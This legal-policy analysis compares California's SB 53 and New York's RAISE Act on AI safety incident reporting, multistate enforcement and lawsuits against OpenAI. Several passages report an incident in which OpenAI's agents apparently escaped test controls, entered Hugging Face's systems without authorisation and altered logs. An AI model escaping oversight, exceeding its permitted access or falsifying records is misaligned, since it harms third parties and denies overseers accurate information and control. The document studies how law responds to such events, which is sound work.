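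New York might even try to date OpenAI's knowledge of the incident to May. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month, and Forlini notes that the company admitted earlier signals could have prompted an earlier response. But the state would have to show that OpenAI then had facts supporting a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had already occurred, and odd behaviour alone would not be enough. The independent reports offer little help, since METR and Redwood agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effectively the company had investigated the problem. Evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June would have to come from the company's records or employees.

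New York's law doesn't say whose "reasonable belief" it means. It might mean that of the engineer who first saw the evidence, or of the executives who decide what to report. In October 2025, Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society predicted in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". He was discussing an earlier version of the bill, but his point also applies to the 72-hour rule.

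The separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger would probably not have applied in either state, because by 20 July the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

### Whether OpenAI reported the incident to California

Neither OpenAI nor California appears to have said publicly whether the company filed a report under SB 53. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, but Cal OES is not named in the statement. Snow's testimony indicates that Cal OES did not think a report was necessary, but OpenAI could still have filed one as a precaution.

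Outsiders have no easy way to find out. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential channel for these reports, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". New York's reports will also be exempt from its public records law.

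An office can still consider an incident that the developer doesn't report, because both laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents and allow the office to review those reports. Hugging Face could have reported the July attack to Cal OES itself, and from January 2027 the victim of a similar attack will be able to report it to both states.

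## Who can settle what the terms mean

New York lets an agency define the undefined terms by regulation, but SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. In California, only the legislature or an appellate court could set a binding definition. The two attorneys general must interpret the terms whenever they decide whether to sue, but judges don't have to accept their interpretations.

### New York: one office makes the rules and another sues

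Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the DFS office adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed". This power covers the whole act, so the office could adopt a rule explaining when a developer has lost control of a model or which techniques count as deceptive. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as one covering what a developer learns after an incident.

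A regulation can fill a gap in the act but can't contradict it. For example, the office could explain what a "reasonable belief" requires, but it could not replace the 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. New York courts also stop agencies from making basic policy choices that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck down indoor smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after lawmakers failed to agree on any.

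Governor Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Section 1429 mentions only reporting and publication when it describes additional requirements, so the state would probably need a new law to make developers build one.

Only the attorney general can sue over the terms that the DFS office defines. She is elected separately from the governor, who appoints the head of DFS, so her office and the DFS office could easily have different priorities.

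Suppose the DFS office published guidance saying that weakening a model's filters does not make the model "substantially modified". The attorney general could disagree and sue a developer for failing to publish a new transparency report. The developer would cite the guidance, but the judge would not have to follow it. If the office had put the same position in a valid regulation, the attorney general would almost certainly lose, because a regulation has the force of law. She would also be in an awkward position, since her office normally defends state agencies' regulations in court.

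Conversely, if the DFS office concluded that a developer had hidden a critical safety incident and the attorney general declined to sue, the office could not collect the penalty itself.

### What New York has issued so far

Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no proposed or final regulation from the DFS office. Davis Polk notes that the office must give notice and take public comments before adopting one. New York's administrative procedure law normally allows at least 60 days for comments, so a regulation proposed in December could not take effect by 1 January unless the office used the emergency procedure.

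The office has issued filing guidance that, according to National Law Review and Infobae, covers registration, deadlines and amended reports. Infobae's account of the 72-hour deadline only restates the act's two triggers. Neither article mentions a definition of any of the disputed terms.

A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' frameworks, according to Infobae. The centre's opinions won't bind a court, but they could influence how much detail the office expects from a framework.

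The department's record in cybersecurity suggests that it may prefer guidance to regulations here too. Its cybersecurity regulation requires financial firms to base their security programmes on a risk assessment but does not describe an adequate assessment. According to Mondaq's *NYDFS Sets Important Expectations For Part 500 Risk Assessments*, the department proposed some detail when it amended the regulation but then removed that detail. On 10 September 2026 it instead sent firms a letter listing common deficiencies and effective practices. For example, it asks firms for a defined, repeatable method but does not prescribe one.

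The letter on risk assessments was the seventh on cybersecurity that the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) had issued since January. It states that it "does not create new obligations", but Mondaq advises firms to expect the department to measure their assessments against it. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026) goes further, saying that examiners will use the letter as their standard.

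The department could use a similar letter to tell AI developers what a framework must contain to describe their practices "in detail". But the letter would probably have less force than the cybersecurity letter. The department examines financial firms and penalises them itself, so they have good reason to follow its informal views. An AI developer would also have to consider whether the attorney general shared those views.

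### California: several bodies with narrow powers

SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to make regulations only to designate federal standards for incident reporting. The agency must also set up reporting channels and review developers' reports, so its staff have to interpret "critical safety incident" in practice. But the California Legislature did not authorise Cal OES to define the term for everyone.

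Cal OES would also have trouble defining the terms informally. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that an agency's policy can be void if it interprets the law for a whole class of cases and the agency skipped the formal procedure for adopting regulations. If Cal OES put a definition of "loss of control" on its reporting form and expected every developer to use it, a developer could argue that the definition was an invalid regulation. Cal OES faces less risk of that challenge when it decides whether a particular event qualifies, as it did with the July attack on Hugging Face.

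By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature would have to pass a bill to change the definitions.

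Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* contrasts this advisory power with the DFS office's power to make rules directly. The contrast is even sharper for the disputed terms, because the three definitions on the department's list all concern who falls under the law and do not include "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques". The department's work could still lead to differences between the two states' laws if California changed its computing threshold and New York kept the current one.

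SB 53 gives California's attorney general no power to make regulations. The legislature has granted that power before, in its 2018 consumer privacy act, which required the attorney general to adopt regulations on a long list of subjects. Under SB 53 he can sue, pass on reports and, from 2027, publish an annual summary of what whistleblowers have told him.

A web search on 4 December 2026 found no regulation or published reporting form from Cal OES. The search did not cover the Department of Technology's publications or the attorney general's advisories, so either office may have issued something relevant.

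The first annual report from Cal OES could give developers some idea of how Cal OES interprets the law. From 1 January 2027, it must publish anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent reports start a year later and may also include recommended changes to the RAISE Act. If the California report shows how many reports Cal OES received and how many it accepted as critical safety incidents, developers will learn whether Cal OES's view of the July attack was typical.

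### Using one federal standard in both states

Each state may accept a federal rule for incident reporting in place of its own, so both could end up using the same one. The DFS office or Cal OES would first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. The federal document does not have to require reports to the state.

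A developer that wanted to use the federal standard would declare this to the state office. If it later failed to meet the standard, it would be violating state law. This could make even voluntary federal guidance enforceable against developers that opted in.

Each state compares the federal standard with its own requirements, and New York's are harder to match. If a federal agency required reports within 48 hours and used the states' definition of a critical safety incident, both states could designate that standard. A developer could then satisfy both states by sending one report to the federal agency and a copy to the DFS office at the same time. Disputes about the standard's meaning would involve the same text in both states, and any explanation from the federal agency would be useful in both.

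If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were ten days, Cal OES could designate the federal standard because ten days is stricter than California's 15. The DFS office would struggle to call ten days substantially equivalent to New York's 72 hours. A developer would then have to follow the federal standard in California and New York's rule in New York, or follow New York's rule in both states.

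The states could diverge further if each designated a different federal standard. One standard might define loss of control as the inability to shut a model down, while the other included any action outside the model's instructions. A developer whose model acted outside its instructions but could still be shut down would then have to report the event in only one state. Even a shared standard might not last, because each office must revoke its designation if the federal document stops meeting the state's conditions. If the federal agency later extended its 48-hour reporting deadline to ten days, New York might have to revoke its designation while California kept its own.

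After New York's March amendments, Davis Polk observed that no suitable federal reporting standard existed yet. The option of using a federal standard also covers only incident reports, so it would not settle what makes a framework "compliant" or a model "substantially modified".

### How much weight courts give each interpretation

The leading California case is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). The state's tax board said Yamaha owed tax on musical instruments it had given away as promotions. The board relied partly on published summaries of its lawyers' opinions. A lower court gave those summaries the same force as regulations, and the California Supreme Court held that this was a mistake.

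The court distinguished between an agency that makes law under a power the legislature has given it and an agency that only explains what it thinks a law means. When an agency makes law, a judge asks whether the regulation is within the agency's power and reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. When an agency only explains a law, the judge decides what the statute means and gives the agency's view as much weight as the circumstances justify. That view counts for more if the subject is technical and the agency has expertise in it, if senior officials considered the question carefully, if the agency has been consistent, or if it invited public comment first.

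By those criteria, the Cal OES position on the July attack would probably carry little weight. Cal OES gave it orally at a hearing, before the findings about the altered logs came out. It could strengthen its position by issuing a reasoned written decision that addresses those findings.

New York courts defer more readily to agencies, but mainly on questions that need specialist knowledge. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), the Court of Appeals said that an agency's interpretation deserves deference when it depends on knowing how an industry operates or on evaluating facts. When the only question is what the legislature's words mean, courts have little reason to defer. The court then rejected a regulation by the state's insurance superintendent, whose department later became part of the Department of Financial Services.

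In *Medical Society of the State of New York v. Serio* (2003), the Court of Appeals upheld the insurance superintendent's use of his rulemaking power to cut the time that people injured in car accidents had to notify an insurer from 90 days to 30. The DFS office could cite that case to defend a regulation on an open question in the RAISE Act. It would have a good claim to deference on whether an incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", because that requires technical judgement. Its view of "reasonable belief" would carry less weight, because judges regularly interpret such phrases.

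An attorney general who is suing can rely less on these cases. In *Culligan Water Conditioning v. State Board of Equalization* (1976), the California Supreme Court declined to defer to an interpretation that was merely the agency's litigating position. A New York judge would likewise treat the attorney general's reading of the RAISE Act as a party's argument. That argument would be stronger if the DFS office had already adopted the same interpretation, particularly in a regulation.

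California's attorney general could also issue a formal opinion if a state official, such as the head of Cal OES, asked for one. California courts give these opinions considerable weight without being bound by them. But a judge might be more sceptical if the attorney general issued the opinion shortly before suing a developer on the same point.

### What the first court ruling would settle

Each state's highest court has the final say on what that state's statutes mean. If the California Supreme Court held that falsifying a log is a "deceptive technique", every other California court would have to follow that reading, but a New York judge interpreting New York's statute would not.

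New York copied the definition from California, so a New York judge would need a reason to interpret the same words differently from a California court. Courts often presume that a legislature borrowing another state's statute also accepts that state's existing court interpretations of it. But there was apparently no California ruling on the definition when New York amended its act in March 2026, so a later ruling would have to persuade New York judges by its reasoning.

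A New York court could easily adopt a California court's reasoning about deception, because the two laws' deception clauses match. A California decision about when a developer "discovered" an incident would be much less helpful, since New York's deadline can also start with a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A DFS regulation could give the New York court another reason to differ. A California judge could consult that regulation as evidence of how a specialist agency understood the same words, but would not have to defer to it.

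A California trial court's decision does not bind other courts, even within the state, but a published decision of the state's Court of Appeal binds all its trial courts. A developer that lost at trial might therefore settle rather than risk an appeal that set an unfavourable definition for the whole industry. Enforcement could then continue for years without an authoritative interpretation.

### Whether to leave the terms open

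One argument for leaving the terms open is that AI changes faster than legislatures act. SB 53's findings call the frontier "rapidly evolving", and a definition of "loss of control" written in 2025 might have covered only a single model escaping from a single computer, not hundreds of agents coordinating through a message board. A precise definition would also show developers exactly how to stay outside it. The laws also leave some matters open so that developers can describe their own practices, for example by explaining in a framework which changes to a model are substantial.

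A company facing a penalty of up to $3 million should be able to find out what the law requires before it acts. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the March amendments addressed Governor Hochul's concerns about specificity by aligning New York's act with California's, but that also brought in terms California had left undefined. Unclear terms can make enforcement harder for the states, even if no court finds them unconstitutionally vague. Cautious developers may report too much while others report nothing, and a judge may hesitate to impose a large penalty on a company whose interpretation was reasonable.

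Advance notice of what the terms mean matters most for incident reports. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to decide whether an event qualifies, which leaves little time to resolve a legal question such as what counts as deception. It has months to write a framework and can revise it later. The DFS office could therefore define the reporting terms by regulation, with examples drawn from real incidents, and leave the framework terms more flexible. The office could revise those examples faster than the legislature could amend the act.

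California would need a new statute to do the same. Cal OES could at least explain its decisions on individual incidents, although it could publish only limited detail because the reports are confidential. Sharing reports between the states would also help the two offices work from the same facts. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry the reports securely. But the offices could still disagree about whether a shared report described a critical safety incident.

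## How state attorneys general investigate and settle together

The two attorneys general could avoid some of these disagreements by investigating a developer together. Neither law requires them to consult each other, so they would have to arrange this themselves. State attorneys general have done so for decades. In a multistate investigation, several offices run one inquiry and usually negotiate one deal, but each can still sue, settle or leave on its own. The political scientist Paul Nolette argues in *Federalism on Trial* (2015) that the states have made national policy through such cases.

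The largest recent example is the states' case against Meta, which ended in August 2026 with a settlement of up to $17 billion. California and New York both took part, although several other states left the group before the case ended.

### From first inquiry to lawsuit

An investigation usually starts when one or a few offices receive complaints or see leaked documents and ask other offices whether they want to join. Many of these contacts come through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), whose members are the 56 state and territory attorneys general. Lawyers often say "NAAG" when they mean a group of states pursuing a company. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*, written by former state lawyers, calls this a misnomer, because the association may administer meetings, grants and working groups but has almost no say in the policy behind them.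 Two attorneys general can investigate an AI developer without anyone else's approval, although NAAG says that at least 36 must approve before it endorses a bill.

In November 2021, eight states announced that they were leading an inquiry into Instagram's effects on young people: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont. In a large group like this one, the states doing most of the work form an executive committee. Its members read the documents, interview witnesses and choose one or more lead states to deal with the company. The other states receive briefings and decide at the end whether to sign any settlement.

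This arrangement helps small offices most. Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022) reports that Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, called multistate cases a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources. California and New York have two of the country's largest offices, and each could investigate a developer alone. If they worked together under their AI laws, they would hardly need a committee, since only Illinois will have a comparable law in 2027. Other states could still join by alleging violations of their general consumer protection laws. Already, 42 states are taking part in an inquiry into OpenAI.

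Before the offices exchange legal analysis, they normally sign a common-interest agreement. A lawyer who shows confidential advice to an outsider can lose the right to withhold it from an opponent in court. The agreement records that the offices share a legal interest and are exchanging material in confidence, which helps them show that they haven't given up that right.

New York courts protect less shared legal advice than California courts do. In *Ambac Assurance v. Countrywide* (2016), New York's Court of Appeals limited the protection to communications about pending or reasonably anticipated litigation. In *OXY Resources v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeal court instead asked whether sharing the advice was reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the client had consulted the lawyer. If the two offices exchanged memos about a developer they expected to sue, both states'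 courts would probably protect them. If they only discussed what "loss of control" means in general, New York courts might not protect the discussion.

The offices then gather evidence. Neither AI law gives its attorney general a new power to issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), so both would use their general powers. Each state can send its own subpoena, or one state can send a subpoena and share the results. The company may also agree to give the whole group one set of documents under a confidentiality agreement, so that it doesn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

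New York's attorney general would still be wise to keep the option of issuing her own subpoena, so she could go to court if the company stalled. Her usual power to issue one comes from section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business. A developer suspected of missing a single reporting deadline might object that the section doesn't apply.

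California law generally gives the attorney general only one year to sue for a penalty payable to the state, and SB 53 doesn't extend that deadline. New York normally allows three years for statutory penalties. The states investigating Meta took almost two years to sue. In an investigation that long, California's attorney general would probably need a tolling agreement, in which the company agrees to pause the deadline while the investigation continues. Without one, he might have to sue before New York was ready.

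### How the Meta case ended

In October 2023, one group of states sued Meta together in federal court in California while others sued in their own courts, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). California and New York joined the federal lawsuit. Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont, four of the eight states that had led the original inquiry, each sued separately. The New Jersey attorney general's release, reprinted in the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Statement by Governor Mikie Sherrill on Historic Multistate Settlement with Meta* (2026), lists 33 states in the federal group, although press reports from the trial count 29.

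The group alleged that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive to children, knew about the risks and hid them from the public. It also alleged that Meta had collected data about children under 13 in violation of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Each state added claims under its own consumer protection law. California used its False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta denied the allegations.

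The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case for the group. Tennessee had sued separately, but Tennessee and Colorado together coordinated the investigation and led the settlement talks, according to The Pathway's *Meta agrees to huge settlement in California court case* (2026). States can evidently share the work of investigating and negotiating even when they file in different courts.

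On 26 August the parties presented a settlement as a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the parental controls but said she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak". The Daily Journal reports that she entered the judgment the same day. The attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories had joined.

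Meta must pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, depending on whether its competitors accept similar terms. It must also limit minors to two hours a day by default, block their overnight use unless a parent allows it, and give an independent auditor broad access to its information. The auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Another order bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* points out that the states can now enforce this order directly, without proving a new violation of consumer protection law.

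These terms are relevant to AI developers because the penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act authorize only monetary penalties. In a joint settlement, a developer could agree to an auditor, a reporting procedure or a limit on dangerous testing that a judge could not order under either clause. It could also agree to a definition. For example, both judgments might state that the developer has lost control of a model whenever the model acts outside its instructions for more than an hour. That definition would apply in both states, but only to that developer.

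### Who gets the money and who can leave

States must agree on how to divide a joint payment, and the members of the executive committee have the most influence. At a panel described in Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process*, attorneys general complained that these committees sometimes choose a split that is unfair to the other states.

The states' shares of the Meta money can't depend on population alone, although News From The States reports that the money follows population. New York has about twice as many people as New Jersey, but it is guaranteed $78.9 million a year and New Jersey $52.6 million, only a third less, according to FOX 5 New York's *Meta's landmark $18 billion settlement*. New Jersey's larger amount per resident may partly reflect its work at the trial. But California also tried the case, and its guaranteed $1.5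 billion over the ten years is about as much per resident as New York's $789 million.

Meta must pay a separate $75 million to reimburse the states' costs, including grants from NAAG, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. An AI case under the two new laws would bring in far less money unless the states counted many violations or added claims under other laws, so reimbursing costs could be a larger part of the bargaining.

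A state can leave a multistate group at any point before it signs and keep all its claims. Florida, New Mexico and Texas stayed out of the Meta settlement. New Mexico sued alone, accusing Meta of misleading users about safety, and won $375 million from a jury in March 2026 (Lima-Strong 2026, *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms*). By August, according to The Pathway, its total had reached about $942 million. That is more than New York's guaranteed share, though New Mexico has roughly a tenth of New York's population.

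New Mexico took a greater risk, though, because it had to win at trial, and Meta said it would appeal the jury's award. Texas reached a separate settlement of $1 billion, while Florida is continuing its case because it considers the joint settlement too weak. If California and New York investigated an AI developer together, each could threaten to leave in the same way. The developer might pay more to settle with both at once, but it would have little reason to make concessions to one state if the other seemed likely to sue anyway.

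### Juul as a closer model for the AI laws

California and New York instead sued Juul Labs, the e-cigarette company, separately. Each filed in its own state's courts in November 2019, alleging that Juul had marketed nicotine to teenagers and misled buyers about its products. In September 2022, 33 other states and Puerto Rico announced a settlement of about $438.5 million. California and New York were not part of it and continued their lawsuits.

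In April 2023, California, New York, Colorado, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Mexico and the District of Columbia jointly settled with Juul for $462 million. California received $175.8 million and New York $112.7 million. Juul also accepted restrictions on marketing to young people and on how retailers sold its products. The seven jurisdictions obtained more than an earlier group of 34 had. One likely reason is that all seven had already sued, so Juul was paying to end lawsuits that could have gone to trial.

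The AI laws fit the Juul pattern better than the Meta one. The states could sue Meta jointly in federal court because state attorneys general may enforce the federal children's privacy law there. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws with no federal counterpart. Federal courts can also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen for that purpose. California and New York would therefore have to file separately unless they also had a federal claim.

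The two attorneys general could still negotiate together and end both cases on the same day, each with its own judgment. If the developer were later accused of breaking a promise that appeared in both judgments, a judge in each state would decide whether it had done so and what to order, and the two judges could disagree.

### What the two offices may show each other

Joint work depends on whether the offices can see the same evidence, and New York can share evidence more freely than California. The table shows the sharing rules for the main kinds of material.

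| Material | California to New York's attorney general | New York to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | Doubtful, because SB 53 names no other state as a recipient | Allowed at the DFS office's discretion |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No clause permits it | Allowed at the DFS office's discretion |
| Whistleblowers' reports under SB 53 | Doubtful, for the same reason as incident reports | No equivalent reports |
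| Documents obtained by subpoena | Allowed if New York agrees to keep them confidential | Generally allowed, subject to any agreement with the developer |

The DFS office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which include California's attorney general. Under Section 1422(5) of the New York State Senate's text, the office must also weigh "the need for coordinating with other governmental agencies". That supports sending a report to California when both states are investigating, though the office has no duty to send one.

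The clause in SB 53 is narrower. According to the copy on Counsel Stack, it covers whistleblowers' reports as well as incident reports, but the only recipients are the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The state agencies are most naturally read as California's, because the Legislature and the Governor are. The drafters also named the federal government expressly and could have named other states in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the same recipients without suggesting that they include anyone in another state.

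California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could answer that New York's attorney general runs a state agency, and that the clause doesn't say "agencies of this state". He could add that the clause permits certain transfers without forbidding others, and that SB 53 must be construed liberally. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but that doesn't help the developer much, because an exemption lets an agency refuse a request but doesn't usually stop it from sharing with another government. Even so, a court would probably find that other states are not on the list of permitted recipients, since the list would be pointless if Bonta could send the reports to anyone.

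The restriction may not matter much for incident reports. New York will receive its own report, usually earlier, and its attorney general can ask the developer for the version it sent to California. The restriction on whistleblowers' reports is more serious because New York has no channel like California's. Bonta could still act on a tip without passing it on. If an employee told him that managers had ignored a safety test, he could subpoena the test records from the developer and then share those.

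Bonta might find it easier to get a developer's internal-use summary from New York than from an agency in his own state. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access to people "with a specific need to know", and the law's sharing clause doesn't cover the summaries, so he would have to show that he needed one for an investigation. New York's DFS office may send him the summary that the same developer filed there.

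New York's act exempts shared reports from its public records law, but that protection doesn't bind California. California's exemption for incident reports covers those "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", and a report Bonta received from New York would not obviously qualify. He would need to rely on another exemption, such as the one for investigative files. The DFS office would therefore have good reason to ask for a written confidentiality agreement first. Gluck also notes that California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing, while New York's may do so at their discretion.

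Subpoenaed material is easier to exchange. California's Government Code makes it a misdemeanour for an officer to reveal private business information obtained by an investigative subpoena, but makes an exception for prosecutors in "any other state" who are responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity and agree to keep the information as confidential as California law requires. This wording suggests that the legislature names other states when it wants to include them, which weakens Bonta's argument about SB 53.

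New York's section 63(12) has no comparable secrecy rule. The state's antitrust and securities laws do make it a crime for investigators to disclose what they learn, but they let the attorney general authorise disclosure. A developer would ask New York for a written promise of confidentiality before handing over sensitive files, and would try to limit which other states could see them. If the two attorneys general planned to work together, they would need to insist that the promise allow them to share the files.

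### Standing groups that could align the two readings

A joint investigation begins only after something has gone wrong, but attorneys general also belong to permanent groups where they could discuss undefined terms in advance. Two groups formed in 2025 are possible models, but neither yet brings California and New York together on frontier AI.

In April 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency announced the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, which it founded with the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined in October. New York, which has no comprehensive consumer privacy law, was not among the ten members. The members agreed to share expertise and coordinate investigations under laws that give consumers similar rights over their data.

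The consortium has no subpoena power and cannot impose penalties, so its members act under their own laws. In September 2025, the California agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut simultaneously contacted businesses that appeared to be ignoring a browser signal telling websites not to sell a user's data. California and New York could do something similar in 2027 by checking every large developer's framework for the same omissions.

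The attorneys general's AI task force covers a broader subject but has weaker ties to enforcement. North Carolina's Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, and Utah's Derek Brown, a Republican, announced it in November 2025 with the Attorney General Alliance, which is separate from NAAG. They wanted it to identify new risks, develop basic safeguards for AI developers and give attorneys general a regular way to coordinate. The announcement did not name California or New York as members, and it gave the group no power to investigate or make its safeguards mandatory.

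OpenAI and Microsoft joined the task force as partners from the start. They can explain how their systems work and what safeguards are practical, which would help a small office with no technical staff. But California and New York could hardly use a group that includes OpenAI to compare confidential evidence about OpenAI or plan a lawsuit against it.

NAAG's antitrust work is a better precedent for regular cooperation among enforcers. *Multistate investigations and litigation* describes a staff-level task force that NAAG formed in 1983 to coordinate state antitrust enforcement and help with joint cases. Staff who work together for years can agree on common questions and learn how other offices interpret similar laws.

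None of these groups can make law or bind a member. If a task force published a definition of "deceptive techniques", an attorney general or a judge could ignore it.

California and New York could instead sign a short agreement of their own. It might require each attorney general to tell the other before suing a developer, require their staffs to compare interpretations of each serious incident, and set confidentiality rules for New York's reports. Cal OES and the DFS office would also have to take part, because they see the reports first. Either attorney general or a successor could withdraw from the agreement.

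## What California, New York and other states did about OpenAI in 2026

California and New York took action over different problems with OpenAI in 2026. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, served a subpoena about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and then sued. Both signed a letter to Congress but, as far as press reports show, they did not investigate the company together.

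The table separates consumer harm from frontier safety. Consumer harm covers what ChatGPT tells its users and what OpenAI does with their data. Frontier safety covers dangerous things a model can do, including during tests, that could harm even people who have never used it.

| Date | Action | California | New York | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Letter to 13 AI companies | Did not sign | Signed | Consumer harm |
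| 12 June 2026 | Coalition's subpoena to OpenAI | Role unclear | Issued the subpoena | Consumer harm |
| After the July attack | Fifteen states' letter to OpenAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Frontier safety |
| September 2026 | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, then a subpoena | Ran both | No reported role | Frontier safety |
| 24 September 2026 | Letter to Congress | Signed | Led the letter | Frontier safety |
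| 1 June and 14 October 2026 | Nine states' lawsuits over ChatGPT | Not a plaintiff | Not a plaintiff | Mostly consumer harm |
| 16 November 2026 | Lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack | Sued | Not a plaintiff | Frontier safety |

### New York's subpoena and the figure of 42 states

OpenAI received the coalition's subpoena on Friday 12 June. It came from the New York attorney general's office, according to the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the document (Lyn, 2026). The states wanted records on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models and company policies. They also asked about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily.

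Most of these subjects concern consumers, but "deep learning models" and "company policies" are broad enough to cover some safety documents, perhaps including OpenAI's frontier AI framework. James sent the subpoena a month before the Hugging Face attack, so she would probably need another to get records of the July tests.

Who took part is less clear. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, counts 42 attorneys general, as does Lyn. The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the investigation who named only New York and Colorado, along with "other states". Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the opening of the Journal's report, which mentions a coalition but gives no number.

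The figure may come from an earlier letter. Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies* records that 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies on 9 December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot output. Lyn treats the coalition behind the subpoena as the same group. If Lyn is right, California was not in the coalition, because Gizmodo found that New York signed the letter but California and Texas did not. If reporters took the number from the letter, the coalition's size is unknown, and California could have joined later. None of these accounts lists California as a participant.

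OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days earlier. The filing may give the states some leverage, since investors dislike open-ended legal risk.

### California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

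Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement that committed the company to security measures. One was an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. If OpenAI broke one of these commitments, California might be able to enforce the agreement without proving a violation of SB 53.

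In early September 2026, he announced a formal investigation of the attack, saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He also said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53. Later that month, however, Politico reported that California was speeding up enforcement of its new AI safety laws, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026).

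Around 30 September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as covering incidents caused by the company's operations and models. He sued less than seven weeks later, whereas the states investigating Meta had taken almost two years to sue.

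Bonta could move faster partly because he had no other states to consult and because OpenAI, METR and Redwood had already published detailed findings. He also sued without all the information he wanted. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to his office, OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about other incidents. He can now ask a judge to order the company to answer.

### What Bonta alleges and what he wants

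Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies that the state may name later.

His first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight.

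Those assurances could matter because a "fraudulent" practice under this statute is easier to prove than ordinary fraud. California courts ask whether the public was likely to be deceived. Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI meant to lie or that a particular customer relied on what it said.

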